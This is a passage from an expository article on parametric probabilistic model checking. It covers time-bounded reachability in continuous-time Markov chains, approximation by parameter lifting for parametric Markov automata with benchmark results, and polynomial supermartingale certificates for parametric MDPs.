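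If the transition probabilities also change from level to level, the reachability probability may not even satisfy a polynomial equation. In an example from *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024), the process jumps from level n to 0 with probability 1/(n(n+1)) and otherwise moves to n+1. Starting at 1, it reaches 0 with probability 1 + cos(√5·π/2)/π, or about 0.703. If we multiply each probability of jumping to 0 by a parameter p, the probability of reaching 0 becomes 1 + cos(π√(1+4p)/2)/(πp), although every transition probability is linear in p.

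### A deadline in continuous time

A continuous-time Markov chain waits a random time in each state before it moves. A transition with rate λ happens within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), if no other transition competes with it. Suppose a repair has an unknown rate of λ per hour and must finish within two hours with probability at least 0.9. Then 1 − e^(−2λ) must be at least 0.9, so λ must be at least (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15. No ratio of polynomials in λ equals 1 − e^(−2λ), because e^(−2λ) shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as λ grows.

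If the device can also break for good at rate μ, the probability of a repair by time t is

λ/(λ+μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

The first factor is the probability that the repair comes before the breakdown, and the second is the probability that one of them happens by time t. Without a deadline, only the first factor remains, and it is rational, so continuous time causes no difficulty by itself.

A limit on the number of steps also keeps the answer rational. It leaves only finitely many paths, so polynomial transition probabilities give a polynomial answer. This argument does not apply to a limit on time, which does not limit the number of steps.

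Suppose the die's coin tosses happen at random moments, at a rate of one per second. With fair coins, the probability of "two" within five tosses is about 0.156. Within five seconds, there may be no tosses or a dozen, and the probability of "two" is about 0.129. For general p and q, the formula for the probability within t seconds contains the terms e^(−(1−√(pq))t) and e^(−(1+√(pq))t), even though the rate of tossing is known.

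Deadlines also make it harder to choose actions. Suppose a technician can work carefully, finishing at rate 1 per hour, or hurry, ending the job at rate 3 per hour but ruining it half the time. Hurrying produces successes at rate 1.5 per hour, so it is better just before the deadline. With more time left, careful work is better because it never ruins the job. The best scheduler therefore can no longer look only at the current state and must also track the time left. It switches from careful work to hurrying when (ln 2)/3 hours remain, or about 14 minutes. Given an hour, it succeeds with probability 0.652, compared with 0.632 for careful work throughout.

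*On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2020) studies such models with known rates. Finitely many switches are always enough, but their exact times are hard to find. For a chain without choices, an algorithm can always decide whether the probability exceeds a threshold. It computes the probability more and more precisely, and the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem on exponentials covers the case where the probability equals the threshold. For models with choices, Majumdar and colleagues proved that an algorithm exists, but they had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, a much stronger statement about exponentials. They also showed that a proof without this assumption would settle a long-standing open problem about when linear dynamical systems cross zero.

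### Parametric Markov automata

Parameter synthesis tools avoid these questions by approximating. An early method, from *Approximate parameter synthesis for probabilistic time-bounded reachability*, divides the parameter ranges of a continuous-time chain into a grid and refines it. In 2026, van de Glind and colleagues extended the problem to parametric Markov automata, where the process waits for a random time in some states and a scheduler picks an action immediately in others. Both the rates and probabilities may contain parameters.

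Their method turns the automaton into a parametric MDP and then applies parameter lifting:

1. Divide the time t into short steps of length δ. A state with total rate λ is left during a step with probability 1 − e^(−λδ), and otherwise the process stays there.
2. Remove the states in which no time passes by merging their actions into the states before them, so that each remaining step takes time δ.
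3. Replace the exponential with polynomials. For a positive number z, e^(−z) lies between 1 − z and 1 − z + z²/2. Using the larger value for the probability of staying gives a lower bound on reaching the target in time, and using the smaller value gives an upper bound.
4. Lift the parameters and compute the bounds for a box. If they do not decide it, split the box or shorten the time steps.

Parameter lifting gives each state its own copy of a parameter. Quatmann and colleagues took this idea from work on continuous-time chains, so the method suits that setting well.

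The first step allows at most one transition per time step, whereas the real process may make several. If λ is the highest rate in the model, the resulting error is at most

1 − e^(−λt)(1+λδ)^(t/δ).

Splitting the box does not reduce this error. For small δ the error is about λ²tδ/2, so reducing it to ε takes about (λt)²/(2ε) steps. With a rate of 10, a deadline of 5 and an error of 0.001, that is 1.25 million steps. The measured times fit this estimate. For a model called erlang, checking a box took 0.12 seconds when the unknown rate was between 1 and 2, but 12.5 seconds when it was between 19 and 20. With a tenth of the error, the second check took 124 seconds.

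Van de Glind and colleagues tested six Markov automata and three continuous-time chains, each with one or two parameters. They first checked whether a single region meets a requirement under their different readings of "some" and "every". All 30 checks gave an answer, 18 in less than a second and the slowest in about three minutes. Many checks could stop early because one parameter value that met or violated the requirement settled the question.

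Mapping the region was much harder. The goal was to decide 99.99% of it within 15 minutes on a laptop. These are the results if one suitable scheduler is enough at each parameter value:

| Model | Type | States | Undecided at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| erlang | automaton | 187 | under 0.01%, after 336 s |
| jobs | automaton | 117 | 0.7% |
| stream | automaton | 176 | 0.7% |
| polling | automaton | 990 | 1.7% |
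| flexible manufacturing | automaton | 1,675 | 2.2% |
| readers and writers | automaton | 842 | 35.2% |
| polling9 | chain | 6,912 | 10.9% |
| tandem | chain | 861 | 18.6% |
| kanban | chain | 4,600 | 26.6% |

Boxes near the border between accepting and rejecting values need both more splitting and shorter time steps, so progress slows down sharply.

For ordinary continuous-time chains, the older program PRISM-PSY is better. It does not divide time into steps, and it decided 99.9% of the region in 67 seconds for kanban and 20 seconds for polling9. However, it requires every parametric rate to be a constant times a parameter, which rules out the tandem model, and it cannot handle automata with choices.

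### Proving a bound with a certificate

With infinitely many states, we can prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target without computing the probability itself. We use a supermartingale, which gives each state a non-negative number whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. If this number starts low and is high at the target, the process cannot be very likely to reach the target.

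In the walk, let c = 3(1−p)/2 and give level n the value cⁿ, with p between 1/3 and 1. The expected value after one step from level n is

(1−p)·cⁿ⁻¹ + p·cⁿ⁺² = cⁿ · (2/3 + 9p(1−p)²/4).

The product p(1−p)² is at most 4/27, so the factor in brackets is at most 1 and the expected value does not increase. This value starts at c on level 1 and equals 1 on level 0, so the probability of reaching level 0 is at most 3(1−p)/2. At p = 1/2 the bound is 0.75, while the true value is 0.618. The bound is loose, but a short calculation proves it for all these values of p without a square root.

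In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate the search for such functions. They first make the parameters part of the state, so a state s with parameter values u becomes the pair (s, u), and u stays the same throughout a run. The result is an MDP without parameters, usually with infinitely many states, in which every requirement has the same probability as before. Existing certificates for MDPs can then cover a whole region at once.

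To prove that the process reaches a target with probability at least r, their certificate V must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at the start.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1−r), its expected value falls by at least a fixed positive amount in the next step.

V is non-negative, so it cannot keep falling forever. The process therefore eventually reaches either the target or a state where V exceeds 1/(1−r), and it reaches such a state with probability at most 1−r.

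Their program represents V as a polynomial in the state and the parameters, with unknown coefficients, and uses an SMT solver to find coefficients that satisfy the conditions. If one good scheduler is enough, the program also represents the scheduler as a polynomial and solves for its coefficients. The result is a formula for the action, which becomes a concrete scheduler once parameter values are inserted. Mallik and Žikelić know of no earlier method that produces schedulers in this form. Because the scheduler may depend on the parameters, it suits an operator who can measure them, but it does not solve the problem of choosing a robust scheduler.

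They tested the program on a random walk over the real numbers between −2 and 150, which starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. In each step the position changes by

a + u₁ + u₂·R,

where the scheduler picks a between 0 and 0.6, u₁ and u₂ are parameters, and R is a random number between −0.75 and 0.25. The walk stops when it leaves the range from 0 to 100. The program splits the parameter space into boxes and tries to prove each one accepting or rejecting, with 25 seconds for each solver call and 15 minutes in total.

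The faster of two solvers (MathSAT5 and Z3) took 91 and 83 seconds to decide 85% of the parameter space in the two versions with one unknown parameter, and 144 seconds with both parameters unknown. Deciding 87.5% took 83 seconds in one single-parameter version and 177 seconds with both parameters unknown, but both solvers ran out of time in the other single-parameter version. With both parameters unknown, MathSAT5 needed 77 seconds to decide 60% of the space, while Z3 needed 214.

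The walk is an easy test of the schedulers because pushing upwards as hard as possible is best whatever the parameters are. In the worked example, where u₁ is between 0.25 and 0.5 and u₂ = 1, the program returns the constant a = 0.6. Every step then goes up by at least 0.1, so the walk is certain to reach the target. A scheduler written as a formula in the parameters would be more useful if the aim were to stay near one level. The average of R is −0.25, so the scheduler a = 0.25u₂ − u₁ would cancel the drift wherever it gives a permitted action.

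The program works only for polynomial models. Polynomial inequalities must describe the sets of states, actions and parameters, and the next state must be a polynomial in the current state, the action, the parameters and random numbers whose moments are known. The certificate and the scheduler must also be polynomials, with a maximum degree fixed in advance. The function cⁿ for the walk on the whole numbers is not a polynomial in n, so the program could not find it. If the search fails, the requirement may still hold, but its proof may need polynomials of higher degree or another kind of function.
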